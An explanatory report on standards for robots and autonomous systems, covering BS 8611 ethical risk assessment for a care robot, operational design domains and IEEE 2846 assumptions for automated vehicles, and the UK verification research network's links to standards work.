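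| Stage | Advice in BS 8611 | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Identify hazards | Consider everyone the robot is likely to affect | Patients, relatives and therapists pick out addiction and deception from the list, and a relative adds the loss of the robot after six weeks |
| Assess the risk | Analyse it in words, numbers or both | In a trial, three of 20 patients refuse at least two visits in a week to stay with the robot |
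| Reduce it by design | Make the design inherently ethical where practicable | The robot never says that it has feelings or will miss the patient |
| Add protective measures | Use safeguards where design is not enough | Each chat ends after 30 minutes, and a therapist gets an alert if the patient asks for more every day |
| Provide information | Allow for users who cannot read or hear it | A therapist explains in person, on the first day, when the robot will leave |
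| Verify and validate | Choose from six suggested methods | Engineers test the time limit, and a psychologist interviews patients a month after the robot has gone |

The team could find the main hazard on the standard's list, which includes robot addiction. BSI's head of manufacturing also named over-dependence on robots as an ethical hazard when the guide was launched, according to FMLink's *BSI standard tackles ethical hazards of robots*. The hazard the relative suggested is easier to miss, because the distress begins only after the robot has left, when the service may have stopped paying attention.

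Assessing the risk is harder. Three patients out of 20 is 15%, but with such a small sample the true rate could be from about 3% to 38%. BS 8611 also suggests that a robot's ethical risk should be no higher than that of a person doing the same thing. The comparison is sensible because patients get attached to therapists too. But if two of 20 patients with a visiting therapist also refused other visits, the team could not tell whether the robot was any worse.

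The team should record how serious the harm is as well as how likely, because missing two visits is much less serious than losing touch with one's family. It also needs to allow time for attachment to develop. Van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, observed that little was known about the long-term effects of emotional attachment to robots.

BS 8611 recommends reducing ethical risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". Removing all the care robot's friendly conversation would be the easiest way to do this, but it could make the robot worse at its job. *Assessing and Addressing Ethical Risk from Anthropomorphism and Deception* (Winkle, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2021) reports a laboratory study in which 92 people did a mock exercise session with Pepper, a humanoid robot. People did significantly more repetitions when Pepper expressed interest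 in them, or claimed to share their opinions about exercise, than when its conversation was socially neutral. A stroke patient might therefore recover less well with a robot that made only neutral conversation.

The standard advises designers to avoid "unnecessary anthropomorphization", but allows some human-like behaviour where a robot needs it to do its job. The team could keep the praise and remove "I'll miss you", since only the praise encourages exercise.

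### What counts as evidence

The verification and validation clause of *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* suggests six methods: validating the robot with its users, asking experts for guidance, verifying the software, running compliance tests, checking the legal position, and studying the economic and social effects. A table in the guide suggests which of these to use for each hazard. For example, it recommends software verification and expert guidance for the hazard that a robot puts inappropriate trust in a human. Because BS 8611 is a guide, it cannot impose a minimum amount of evidence, so expert guidance could mean anything from one conversation with a psychologist to a two-year study by a panel.

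Software verification suits the care robot's time limit, because "No chat lasts longer than 30 minutes" is precise enough for model checking. Engineers could also test it quickly. But only validation with patients could show whether the limit makes them less dependent, because a patient might spend the rest of the day waiting for the next chat. The clause states that a precise ethical specification may be hard to obtain and that validation may give different results with different users.

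The clause also describes an "ethical verification system" that runs separately from the main control system and monitors the ethical outcomes of the robot's actions, much as the safety system in Safe-ROS monitors for obstacles. A robot could have several, each covering one concern. On the care robot, one might record how long the patient talks to the robot each day, while another, which protects privacy, flags that recording as a problem. Somebody has to decide in advance which should take priority, and the 2016 edition gives little guidance on such conflicts.

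### Published applications and criticism

Winfield and Winkle applied the method to RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear that later served as an example for IEEE 7001. They rated the risk of addiction as medium and suggested a function that makes the bear "sleep" to limit playing time. They considered the risk that parents would rely too much on the bear as a childminder so serious that they recommended removing that function. They also found hazards that they say the standard does not list, including weak security and parts that nobody can repair.

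McGinn, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical assessment of a hospital disinfection robot*, applied a similar process to a real robot being introduced to the radiology department of a European hospital. They first used an "ethics canvas", which prompts a team to think through a technology's effects. They identified 49 likely effects on the people involved, 11 ways that failure or misuse could affect the service, and eight mitigating measures. They then applied the BS 8611 method, which identified nine risks with a high likelihood and led to eight further measures. The second assessment was clearly worth doing, but the order matters because its eight measures exclude any that the canvas had already produced.

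Winkle and colleagues object that the standard warns against deception without defining it or explaining why it is wrong. Most participants in their laboratory study thought the robot was either not deceptive or deceptive but acceptable, often because it was obviously a machine following a program. Of the 52 people who met one of the two friendlier versions, only three found its behaviour unacceptable.

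In a second, online study, 121 people watched videos of three versions of Pepper guiding a patient. One version claimed to have feelings, one was friendly but open about being a robot, and one was neutral. About half said they would prefer to work with the version that claimed to have feelings. The researchers conclude that the risk of deception is fairly low and that designers should let users choose how human-like a robot seems, instead of avoiding human-like behaviour wherever possible.

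This evidence has limited relevance to the stroke patient. All the participants were non-vulnerable adults, and none lived with the robot for weeks. Asking people whether a robot has deceived them can also only detect deception they have noticed. A lonely patient who chose the most human-like setting might be choosing the one most likely to cause dependence.

Some interview participants thought it deceptive for the care robot to comment on exercises that it was not properly monitoring, a problem its developer could fix. A robot that says "well done" after a badly performed stretch could mislead patients about their recovery, whether or not they believe it has feelings.

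### When two assessors disagree

Physical hazards are easier to assess partly because engineers have agreed how to measure them. AMT/10's list of published documents includes ISO/PAS 5672:2023, which sets out how to measure the forces and pressures when a robot touches a person. Two laboratories that test the same arm should therefore get similar figures, which they can compare with a limit.

There is nothing comparable for most ethical hazards. Winfield and Winkle call ethical risk assessment subjective and note that no agreed measures exist for hazards such as trusting a robot too much. Cultural differences may also make some people more vulnerable than others. Of two assessors following BS 8611, one might count the stroke patients' refused visits and rate the risk of dependence as high, while the other might ask whether the patients are happy with the robot and rate it as low.

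The two studies by Winkle and colleagues show how much the choice of method can affect the results. In the laboratory, nine of the 24 people who met the neutral robot called it deceptive but acceptable. In the online study, the overwhelming majority said none of the robots was deceptive, even though one was designed to reproduce the friendlier behaviour from the laboratory. The researchers suggest that deception may be easier to dismiss on video than in person, and recommend that assessors let people interact with the robot.

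A defender of the standard could reply that a recorded assessment can at least be challenged, especially if it gives reasons. If the risk of dependence is recorded as "medium, because three of 20 patients refused two or more visits in a week", a relative can object that one refused visit is already a warning sign, and a statistician can object to the sample. Six months later, the service can compare the rating with what happened. Winfield and Winkle similarly advise design teams to involve psychologists or social scientists and a wide range of users rather than rely on their own judgement, and to repeat the assessment throughout the product's life.

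This reply is reasonable, but it depends on somebody outside the team seeing the record, which BS 8611 cannot require. Outside scrutiny is also weakest in private homes, where the stroke patient would use the robot. Winfield and Studley (2023), in *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI*, argue that personal care robots in UK hospitals and care homes probably come under the workplace safety regulator, but that the same robots have no regulatory oversight in private homes. No agency is responsible for investigating robot accidents there either. The rehabilitation service could partly make up for this by refusing to lend out a robot until the supplier has handed over its ethical risk assessment, and by giving a copy to the patient's family.

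## Stating where a system is meant to work: operating domains and assumptions

The rehabilitation service's risk assessment covers stroke patients who keep a robot for six weeks. It is little help to a family that wants to keep the robot for a year, because nobody has studied what a year with it does to a patient. Claims about physical safety likewise hold under certain conditions and may fail under others.

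*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to a mathematical model of safe driving, argues that nobody can ensure a vehicle's future safety without assuming something about how other vehicles will behave. On a full motorway, for example, a car in the middle lane cannot stop its neighbours from steering into it. Standards for automated vehicles therefore state both the places, weather and traffic that a vehicle can handle and the behaviour its developers expect from other road users.

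### Writing down the domain

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020) sets out how to describe one for a road vehicle. BSI published it as PAS 1883 in August 2020, and it informed the international standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), which is still current.

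BSI withdrew the 2020 document on 25 March 2025. Its replacement, BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025), keeps the number PAS 1883 but is a guide to applying the ISO standard. A contract that cites "PAS 1883" without a year could therefore refer to either a withdrawn specification or a guide that contains no requirements.

ISO 34503 mainly concerns vehicles at levels 3 and 4 of a common scale of driving automation. A level 3 vehicle drives itself but may prompt a person to take over, while a level 4 vehicle doesn't need a person to take over within its ODD. A level 5 vehicle would work everywhere, so its ODD would have no limits.

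The standard sorts conditions into three classes. Scenery covers things that stay in one place, such as lanes, junctions and traffic lights. Environmental conditions include weather, light, dust and data connections. Dynamic elements are the traffic and the vehicle itself, including its speed. Each class has many subdivisions, and developers can add their own.

A developer who allows a broad category of conditions in the operating domain claims that the vehicle can cope with everything in that category. For example, the 2020 PAS suggests bands for rain, from light (under 2.5 mm an hour) to cloudburst (over 100 mm an hour), so allowing "rain" without specifying a band includes cloudbursts.

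A numerical rainfall limit can be ambiguous if it doesn't state the period it covers. If a shower falls at 60 mm an hour for five minutes and the rest of the hour is dry, the hourly average is only 5 mm. A vehicle with a limit of 10 mm an hour would be within its ODD based on the hourly average, but far outside it during the shower. The 2020 PAS therefore requires developers to state the period and area that a rainfall figure covers. However, its own example, from the Capri project's off-road trial at Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London, allows rain "up to 10 mm/h" without stating either. According to BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, the scope of the 2025 guide includes detailed examples of how to describe rain and wind over space and time.

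Conditions can also depend on each other. The 2020 PAS describes one imaginary vehicle twice, first in a checklist and then in structured sentences. The checklist allows motorways, and the sentences add that the vehicle may not use them in the rain. ISO 34503 includes rules for writing such conditional statements. In one of its examples, a vehicle may travel at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain.

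Structured sentences can still contain mistakes. The imaginary vehicle's ODD allows curves with a radius of less than "1/500 m", which is 2 millimetres. Khastgir presumably meant a radius of at least 500 metres. In the Capri example, the checklist allows only small depths of snow and standing water, but the sentences allow both without a limit. A tester working from the sentences could drive the vehicle into a deep puddle and believe the test was within the ODD.

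### From a domain to a set of tests

ISO distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, the conditions in which somebody wants to use the vehicle. Suppose a council wants a shuttle for a route where rain sometimes reaches 20 mm an hour, but the shuttle's limit is 10 mm. The council can find this gap before buying the shuttle and ask what it will do when rain exceeds its limit. ISO acknowledges that no practical ODD covers everything a vehicle may meet, so the vehicle also needs a fallback.

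Testers should test the vehicle inside its ODD, across the boundary and outside it, where its self-driving mode should not start. ISO 34503 does not explain how to test each condition, and it sets no requirements for monitoring the conditions. It does not specify, for example, how accurate the shuttle's rain sensor must be.

Several BSI Flex documents help with other parts of the work:

- BSI's *Formalised natural language description of scenarios for automated driving systems* (Flex 1889) provides structured English for test scenarios, so that a safety engineer who does not write code can specify one. Version 2.0 dates from September 2023. According to BSI, it does not cover how to assess or approve a vehicle as safe.
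- BSI's *Behaviour taxonomy for automated driving system (ADS) applications* (2025) (Flex 1891) classifies what the vehicle and other road users do within an ODD. BSI took comments on version 1.0 until the end of July 2025.
- BSI's *Minimal risk events (MRX) for automated vehicles* (2025) (Flex 1888) is a guide to choosing the manoeuvre that brings a vehicle to a minimum-risk condition. Version 2.0 dates from March 2025.
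- BSI's *Connected and automated mobility (CAM) vocabulary* (Flex 1890) defines 131 terms in its sixth version, which reflects the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024.

For the shuttle, a tester could take "rain at 10 mm an hour" from the ODD and "cyclist cuts in" from the behaviour taxonomy, then combine them in a Flex 1889 scenario. The tester still has to decide how close the cyclist comes and at what speed.

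### What to assume about other road users

An ODD may allow cars and cyclists without stating how hard a car might brake or how sharply a cyclist might swerve. For each of a set of scenarios, IEEE 2846-2022, the "Standard for Assumptions in Safety-Related Models for Automated Driving Systems", lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that a safety-related model has to consider. Such a model represents the parts of driving behaviour that matter for safety, and may be an equation or a driving policy. In a report on the draft of the standard, which IEEE (2022) lists as active, IEEE (2021) gave examples including speed, direction, rate of turning, braking ability and response time.

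The developer still has to find suitable values. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) derived some from recorded traffic for four scenarios, but left roundabouts, motorways and hidden road users for later work.

IEEE 3321-2024, a recommended practice published in April 2025, describes how to set assumptions. Users first identify the scenario and the relevant road users and part of the operational design domain (ODD). They then decide which assumptions apply, and revise them as the scene changes, for example when a pedestrian waiting at the kerb steps into the road. Finally, they choose values for the assumptions and check them against the safety performance they want.

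An amendment, IEEE 2846a-2025, adds lane changes and more types of road user. According to IEEE (2026), the approved draft was on sale in May 2026 and the formal edition was due that summer.

According to the IEEE working group's page, *WG*, IEEE 2846 does not cover errors in perception and prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

### A safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, show how such assumptions enter a proof. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into mathematical rules. The first is not to hit someone from behind. A car obeys it by keeping at least this distance from the car in front:

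d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + ρa)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v and u are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates by at most a during that time and then brakes by at least b. The front car brakes by at most B.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, or about 45 mph. The rear car responds in half a second, with a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. In the worst case, it speeds up to 21 metres per second and covers 10.25 metres before it brakes, then needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres. The safe distance is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres.

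Comparing the stopping points is enough because b is smaller than B. Once the front car is slower than the rear car, the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped, so the cars are closest either at the start or at the end.

To extend this to a whole journey, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define a "proper response". When the gap falls below d, the rear car has ρ seconds to react and must then brake at a rate of at least b until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Once stopped, it may not move off until the gap is safe. Every dangerous period then begins at a distance from which the car can stop in time and ends without a collision, so repeating the argument for each period covers the journey. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the rules for cars travelling in the same direction and towards each other.

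The table changes only B, the assumed braking of the front car. The last column assumes that every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the safe distance.

| Assumed limit on the front car's braking | Safe distance | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 32.0 m | 1,940 |
| 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | 1,590 |
| 39 m/s² (about 4g, a racing car) | 60.3 m | 1,100 |
| No limit (the front car could stop dead) | 65.4 m | 1,020 |

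The proof is valid in every row because it establishes only that the rear car will not hit a front car that brakes no harder than B. If a developer assumes B is 6 and the front car brakes at 8, a rear car that started 32.0 metres behind and did only the minimum would need about 8.3 metres more room, and would hit the stationary car at roughly 18 mph.

The ODD affects the calculation too. If rain cuts the rear car's guaranteed braking from 4 to 3, the safe distance with B = 8 grows from 40.4 to 58.8 metres. A developer who allows rain in the ODD but calculates distances for a dry road has made two incompatible claims.

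### Who chooses the numbers

A larger B makes the assumption safer but leaves less room for traffic, so choosing it is partly a social decision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set such values. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) warns that manufacturers may make different assumptions if rules leave "harsh braking" undefined. It also warns that planning for a racing car's braking would make vehicles far too cautious. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) found few such assumptions in regulation at the time, one of which was a German rule about the vehicle ahead.

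IEEE 2846 defines a behaviour as reasonably foreseeable if it is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The definition sets no minimum rate, and what developers can measure depends on how far their vehicles drive. Suppose a car ahead brakes harder than 6 metres per second squared once every million miles. Waymo's fleet drove 50 million miles in three months of 2026, so it would have recorded about 50 cases. A start-up that drives 10,000 miles a month would take about eight years to record one, and until then it could sincerely report that it had never seen such braking.

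In May 2026, the eight voting members of the group behind IEEE 2846 were all companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nvidia, while regulators attended occasionally as observers. These companies have the data and the expertise, but some also benefit from assumptions that let their cars drive closer to others. A regulator therefore has good reason to ask for the recordings behind a value of B as well as the value itself.

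### Leaving the domain and describing it wrongly

A vehicle can fail because it leaves its operational design domain (ODD) or because the ODD, or an assumption behind it, is wrong, and these two kinds of failure need different remedies.

If a shuttle's rain limit is 10 mm an hour and a storm brings 15, the shuttle has left its domain. A sensor can detect this, but ISO also expects the vehicle to forecast the exit early enough to slow down, prompt a person to take over or move to a minimum-risk condition. If the shuttle needs 40 seconds to reach a lay-by and rain can rise from 6 to 10 mm an hour in that time, it has to start heading there when rain reaches 6 mm an hour.

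Comparing sensor readings with the ODD does not help if the ODD is wrong. The 2020 PAS lists surface contamination, such as leaves, as a condition to consider, but the ODD for the Capri trial, which took place in a park, does not mention it. A vehicle braking there on wet leaves in November could still slide into somebody even if the rain has stopped, the ODD allows wet surfaces, and every reading is within its limits.

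*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), a response to RSS, finds that variable conditions make it hard to guarantee safety without restricting the vehicle too much. A car could use different braking figures for different parts of its ODD, such as dry asphalt and wet cobbles, but it may then select the wrong part. If it selects "wet asphalt" on wet leaves, the distance it calculates will be too short.

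A runtime monitor on the brakes could help reveal such errors. A vehicle that brakes at 4 metres per second squared stops from 5 metres per second in about 3.1 metres. If it takes 5 metres, it braked at only 2.5 metres per second squared, regardless of the surface described in the ODD. One such stop should lead somebody to inspect the path, add leaves to the ODD, and either lower the assumed braking or keep the vehicle off that path in autumn.

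### Homes, mines and hospitals

An ODD is easier to specify for road vehicles because highway authorities build roads to common designs and weather services measure rain in common units. Other places have no equivalent of ISO 34503, so Leahy and colleagues want a more general form of ODD for settings such as homes.

The Capri trial, held in a park, shows the limits of a checklist made for roads. Of the 44 entries in its checklist, 19 are marked "Not applicable", including every entry on lanes and signs. People on foot were presumably the main concern, but the written ODD covers them only as "vulnerable road users".

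The three broad classes carry over better than the detailed list. The table applies them to three robots from earlier examples, with illustrative entries.

| | Hospital delivery robot | Mine survey drone | Care robot at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Doors, lifts, bed bays | Tunnels, haul roads | Stairs, rugs, furniture |
| Environmental conditions | Wet floors, wireless signal | Dust, darkness, air currents | Lighting, noise |
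| Dynamic elements | Beds, staff, patients | Trucks, miners | The patient, visitors, pets |
| A condition that is hard to monitor | A patient is confused after surgery | The roof has become loose | The patient has stopped seeing friends |

The last row is the main difficulty. ISO requires an objective measurement for each attribute and expects the vehicle to detect whether it is still within its limits. A road vehicle can detect rain with a sensor, but the delivery robot has no sensor that can detect whether a patient is confused. The hospital may have this information in its records, and could send the robot a list of bays to avoid without revealing why.

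The delivery robot also needs assumptions about how people behave, and these involve the same trade-off as on the road. Suppose it travels at 1 metre per second, takes 0.3 seconds to respond and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. It needs 0.8 metres and 1.3 seconds to stop. If a person walks towards it at 1.4 metres per second, it must start responding when they are 3.1 metres apart to stop half a metre short. For a child running at 3 metres per second, that distance is 5.2 metres. Slowing the robot to 0.3 metres per second reduces the distance for the child to 2.4 metres, but deliveries would take more than three times as long. No standard comparable to IEEE 2846 specifies which speed the hospital should assume, and a children's ward and an office corridor may need different values.

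A mine may be the easiest of the three places to define operating conditions for, despite its dust and darkness, because one operator controls who and what goes in. The operator can list the conditions and enforce them by closing a tunnel or keeping trucks off a haul road during flights. However, mining changes the surroundings, so someone has to date the list and renew it after each blast. A hospital has similar control over its corridors but much less over its visitors.

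Homes are the hardest settings because each one is different, residents can rearrange them whenever they like, and nobody can reasonably forbid a patient to have visitors just to keep a robot within its ODD. Before lending out a robot, the rehabilitation service could survey each home, record the stairs, the pets and how well the patient can see and hear, and agree with the family which changes should prompt a call. It would also have to repeat the survey during the six weeks, because a patient who is recovering well may start walking around rooms that the first survey left out.

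## The UK network and the research communities that followed

A committee writing an equivalent of ISO 34503 or IEEE 2846 for homes and hospitals would need research to draw on. In 2015 a UK network began connecting people who do such research with each other and with regulators and standards bodies. Several of its organisers have since worked on IEEE and BSI documents, so its history is one way to check whether research on verification changes what standards require.

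### Who the network brought together

Michael Fisher, a computer scientist then at the University of Liverpool, led the Network on the Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder of UK research, funded the network. *Verification & Validation of Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, 2015) gives the funding period as three years from 1 September 2015, but the University of Liverpool's *Verification Group* lists the project as running from 2015 to 2019, so it seems to have lasted a little longer than planned. The network linked researchers from 34 universities, according to the Autonomy and Verification Network, a later group that Fisher also leads.

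The UK Verification and Validation Network, as it also called itself, set out to highlight case studies, define research challenges, write a roadmap, and take the results to industry, government and the public. Fisher wanted it to cover every technique, from formal proof to validation with users, and applications as different as surgery and precision farming. This breadth was useful because someone certifying a hospital robot needs results from both the expert who proves properties of its decision rules and the one who tests its brakes, and those two experts may never meet.

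The University of Liverpool's *Organisation* names a steering group of ten academics, including Alan Winfield, whose work on transparency and robot ethics is connected with IEEE 7001 and BS 8611. The eight advisers included Stephen Cameron, an Oxford academic who sat on BSI's committee for robots and robotic devices, and people from EPSRC, the innovation agency Innovate UK and the nuclear site operator Sellafield. The network therefore had a link to BSI and a likely user of its research from early on. None of the advisers listed came from a regulator, though the list was still open to additions.

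The early events were mostly for researchers. The University of Liverpool's *Activities* lists a one-day workshop on verifying software agents in September 2015 and a winter school in York that December, with bursaries for PhD students at both. A workshop on industry's view of verification was planned for Sheffield in July 2016, but the page still lists it as unconfirmed.

### The workshop for regulators

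The event most closely related to standards was a one-day workshop on law, regulation and verification in London on 22 February 2016. The Network on the Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems announced speakers from the Civil Aviation Authority, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the Rail Safety and Standards Board, the government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, and BSI. It said academics needed regulators' input to make their techniques practical enough for regulatory use.

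The organisers asked each speaker to imagine two stages. In the first, software can replace any human capability in the speaker's industry. In the second, it can also make any decision that a driver, operator or engineer usually makes. The speakers were to explain whether their safety rules already covered each stage, what was missing, and whether any decisions should never be left to software.

Trains are an example of why the second stage is harder. Software that brakes at a red signal replaces a driver's action, and a regulator can assess it much like other signalling equipment. Software that detects smoke in a tunnel and must decide whether to stop or continue replaces the driver's judgement. Regulators may have controlled that judgement mainly through the driver's training and licence, which do not apply to software.

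The workshop appears to have gone ahead, since the University of Liverpool lists it without the warning attached to the July event. But there seems to be no published account of the regulators' answers, so the workshop cannot be credited with changing any rule or standard. Fisher and colleagues later addressed similar questions in a framework for certification, which proposes a roadmap towards regulatory guidelines and sets separate challenges for researchers, engineers and regulators. The workshop may have influenced the framework, but the similarity alone is weak evidence of that.

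### The successors, and which are active

As members of Fisher's Liverpool laboratory moved to other universities, they kept working together as the Autonomy and Verification Network. It now has members at universities including Manchester, Nottingham, Aberdeen, and Modena and Reggio Emilia, and lists standards and policy as one of its themes. It is a research collaboration, much narrower than the old network of 34 universities.

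More money came through the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme, which funded several research "nodes" nationally. The University of York's *Trustworthy Autonomous System* describes the Verifiability Node as a £3 million project led by Mohammad Mousavi, Ana Cavalcanti and Jim Woodcock. Aarhus University's *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Verifiability* gives its length as 42 months. *Trustworthy autonomous systems through verifiability* (Mousavi, Cavalcanti, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) summarised the node's work in early 2023, so the original grant should have ended by the summer of 2026 at the latest. The Autonomy and Verification Network's website still lists the node as current.

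The Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems (FMAS) workshops attract specialists in mathematical verification, while the Agents and Robots for reliable Engineered Autonomy (AREA) workshops attract people who build robots and software agents, which are programs that act on explicit beliefs and goals. Farrell and colleagues, who include organisers of both series, write that FMAS often lacks detailed industrial-scale examples and that people at AREA tend not to know what formal methods can do.

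Two separate events share the name ERAS, for "Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems". The FMAS and AREA organisers held a workshop under that name in June 2024. An IEEE conference of the same name first met in Worcester, Massachusetts, in May 2025, according to the *Foreword to the Proceedings of the 2025 IEEE International Conference* (2025). Three IEEE technical committees supported the conference, including the one on verifying autonomous systems.

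| Community | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| UK network | Ended in 2019 |
| Autonomy and Verification Network | Active |
| Verifiability Node | Original grant period over |
| FMAS | Active as of June 2026, according to Farrell and colleagues |
| AREA | Active, with papers for its sixth workshop due in June 2026 |
| IEEE ERAS conference | Active, with a second meeting in Zagreb in May 2026 |

The AREA entry is based on the call for papers for the *6th Workshop on Agents and Robots for reliable Engineered Autonomy* (2026), which did not yet include a programme. Fisher, now at the University of Manchester, is also academic lead of CRADLE, a robotics centre that the university runs with the engineering company Jacobs.

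None of these groups has fully replaced the UK network. The workshops and the conference give researchers somewhere to publish, and CRADLE connects them with one company. No current UK body seems to exist mainly to bring verification researchers from every discipline together with several regulators.

### The 2026 report on reliable autonomous systems

Thirty people attended the five-day ERAS workshop at the Lorentz Center in the Netherlands in 2024. Farrell and colleagues published the resulting report on 25 June 2026. Its discussions draw on 11 case studies, including a robot that guides a patient's first assessment in an emergency department, a firefighting drone, and a nuclear inspection robot with a separate safety system, as in Safe-ROS.

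The case studies are at different stages. For a robot arm that grasps space debris, engineers wrote 20 requirements and deliberately introduced faults. Runtime monitors could detect the faults, but tests on a physical rig showed that hardware limits could prevent the arm from meeting requirements it had seemed to meet in simulation. The emergency department system uses rules written by clinicians, but nobody has yet evaluated it with real patients.

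To compare such different systems, one group at the workshop scored each case study from 0 to 5 on ten characteristics, such as the complexity of its perception and how quickly a person would have to take over. Every system scored 4 or 5 for risk, but the scores for regulation ranged from 1 to 5. The group suggested scoring verification techniques in the same way, so that a developer could look for a technique whose strengths match the system's difficulties. This could help someone choose a method under P2817, but the group scored only systems, not techniques, and describes its scores as subjective.

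To produce a roadmap, three groups filled in a blank timeline, and the organisers merged the results. The outputs they want fall into three periods:

- **Within 10 years:** benchmark case studies, standard terminology, scoring schemes and templates for evidence.
- **In 10 to 20 years:** languages for specifying what each component assumes and guarantees, automatic generation of monitors, reusable patterns for assurance cases, and tools that work together.
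- **After more than 20 years:** systems that verify themselves, broad acceptance by regulators, and certified systems that combine learned components with explicit reasoning.

Farrell and colleagues concede that the roadmap needs more clearly defined deliverables. It includes "standard terminology", for example, but does not specify who should agree it or how to tell when it is finished. The timing of regulatory acceptance also looks late, since driverless taxis already carry passengers in several cities. "Broad" acceptance may mean acceptance in every industry, but regulators will have to decide about many individual systems long before then, using whatever evidence exists.

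The report's most direct criticism of existing standards is that they do not suit systems that adapt, learn and work in open environments. Such systems can change after assessment, and engineers often cannot state precisely what learned behaviour should be. Farrell and colleagues give the example of a robot that should "be polite and let people pass when culturally appropriate".

This criticism is plausible but very general. Farrell and colleagues do not go through any standard clause by clause to show where it fails. They also describe ISO 26262 as a standard for autonomous vehicles, although it covers the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles generally. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a review by the safety consultancy Adelard for ONR, supports part of the criticism. It finds that AI applications generally lack a specification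 of expected behaviour, and that assuring a system that keeps learning in use is probably infeasible in most cases. But it lists newer documents that fill some of the gap, including ISO/PAS 8800:2024 on AI in road vehicles.

The 2024 workshop's participant list is another reason for caution. It gives a company affiliation for only one person and includes nobody from a regulator or standards body, although some participants, including Fisher, sit on standards committees. The workshop published its answers, but regulators seem not to have taken part. Regulators did attend the 2016 workshop, which left no published answers.

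### Shared names and what they prove

The University of Manchester's *Autonomy and verification* describes its group's research as feeding into standards and regulations. The easiest evidence of this to find is that the same people do the research and the standards work.

| Person | Research role | Work on standards |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Fisher | Led the UK network | IEEE 7009 working group; BSI's AMT/10 committee, including BS 8611 |
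| Alan Winfield | Steering group of the UK network | Lead author of the paper on the draft of IEEE 7001 |
| Louise Dennis | Leads the Manchester group | Co-author of the same paper |
| Marie Farrell | Co-organised the 2024 ERAS workshop | Lead author of a progress report on IEEE 7009 |
| Matt Luckcuck | Co-organised the 2024 ERAS workshop | Co-author of the same progress report |

The University of Manchester's *Committees* lists Fisher's roles, including chair of a new BSI committee on sustainable robotics. Fisher also used to co-chair the IEEE technical committee. Farrell, Luckcuck and Fisher wrote *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* with five others. Fisher and Dennis co-wrote the Grand Challenges paper by Leahy and colleagues, which acknowledges the Verifiability Node's grant.

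This shows that the committees had access to the research, but not that the research changed the text of the standards. A working group that includes Fisher can ask him what model checking can do. But both IEEE and BSI require broad agreement, so no single member can insert a favourite method. Danit Gal and later Ken Wallace chaired the IEEE 7009 group, and neither appears among the UK network's organisers. Committees also tend to recruit people who already share their concerns, so a standard and a member's research may agree because both reflect a common view in the field.

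Standards can also influence research. When Fisher, Luckcuck and Dennis wrote guidance for the nuclear industry, they took their definitions of ethical hazard and ethical risk from BS 8611. Safe-ROS has a separate safety system partly because the nuclear industry already expects safety and control systems to be independent.

The research may have made a difference that the published standards don't show. Standards tend to cite other standards and seldom credit research papers, so a clause could come directly from research without citing it. An expert may also do the most good by persuading a committee to drop a bad requirement, and readers of the published text would not know.

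The clause on a separate "ethical verification system" in the 2016 edition of BS 8611 may be the best candidate for a traceable clause. At the time, Fisher, Winfield and Dennis were working together on Verifiable Autonomy, a project that included checking whether software agents met legal and ethical requirements, so the people, dates and subject all fit. However, the roboticist Ronald Arkin had proposed an "ethical governor" for military robots several years earlier, and the committee could have taken the idea from elsewhere. Minutes or successive drafts with the reasons for each change would show where it came from.

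### Working with the nuclear regulator

The collaboration with ONR is much better documented. According to *Regulating Safety and Security in Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck and Farrell, 2020), it began because ONR's guidance described good practice in general terms that were hard to turn into precise specifications, and none of it dealt specifically with autonomous systems. The researchers ran two workshops with ONR, nuclear operators and robot developers. At the second, participants considered how the hazards of four real or proposed robots would change if each robot controlled itself. Two of the robots were for laser cutting and two were for remote handling or maintenance.

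Some of the answers were specific to nuclear sites. A robot that breaks down there may force a person to enter the radioactive area it was meant to keep people out of, so reliability matters more than in a warehouse. The workshops also showed that there was no standard good practice for building autonomous robots that can be robustly verified.

Luckcuck, Fisher and Dennis then wrote RAIN's white paper, *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), with three members of ONR's staff. RAIN was a publicly funded research hub for robotics and AI in the nuclear industry. The white paper supplements existing standards with seven recommendations, including clear definitions of each task, requirements that engineers can trace into the finished system, and hazard assessments that cover ethical risks.

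Before automating a task, developers should study how a human operator does it safely, including any unwritten practices. They should keep existing physical barriers and remote control as backups. A learned component should not control the robot directly, and a simpler "governor" that engineers can analyse should check its output. In a laser-cutting robot, for example, the learned component could suggest where to cut, and the governor would block any cut near a pipe.

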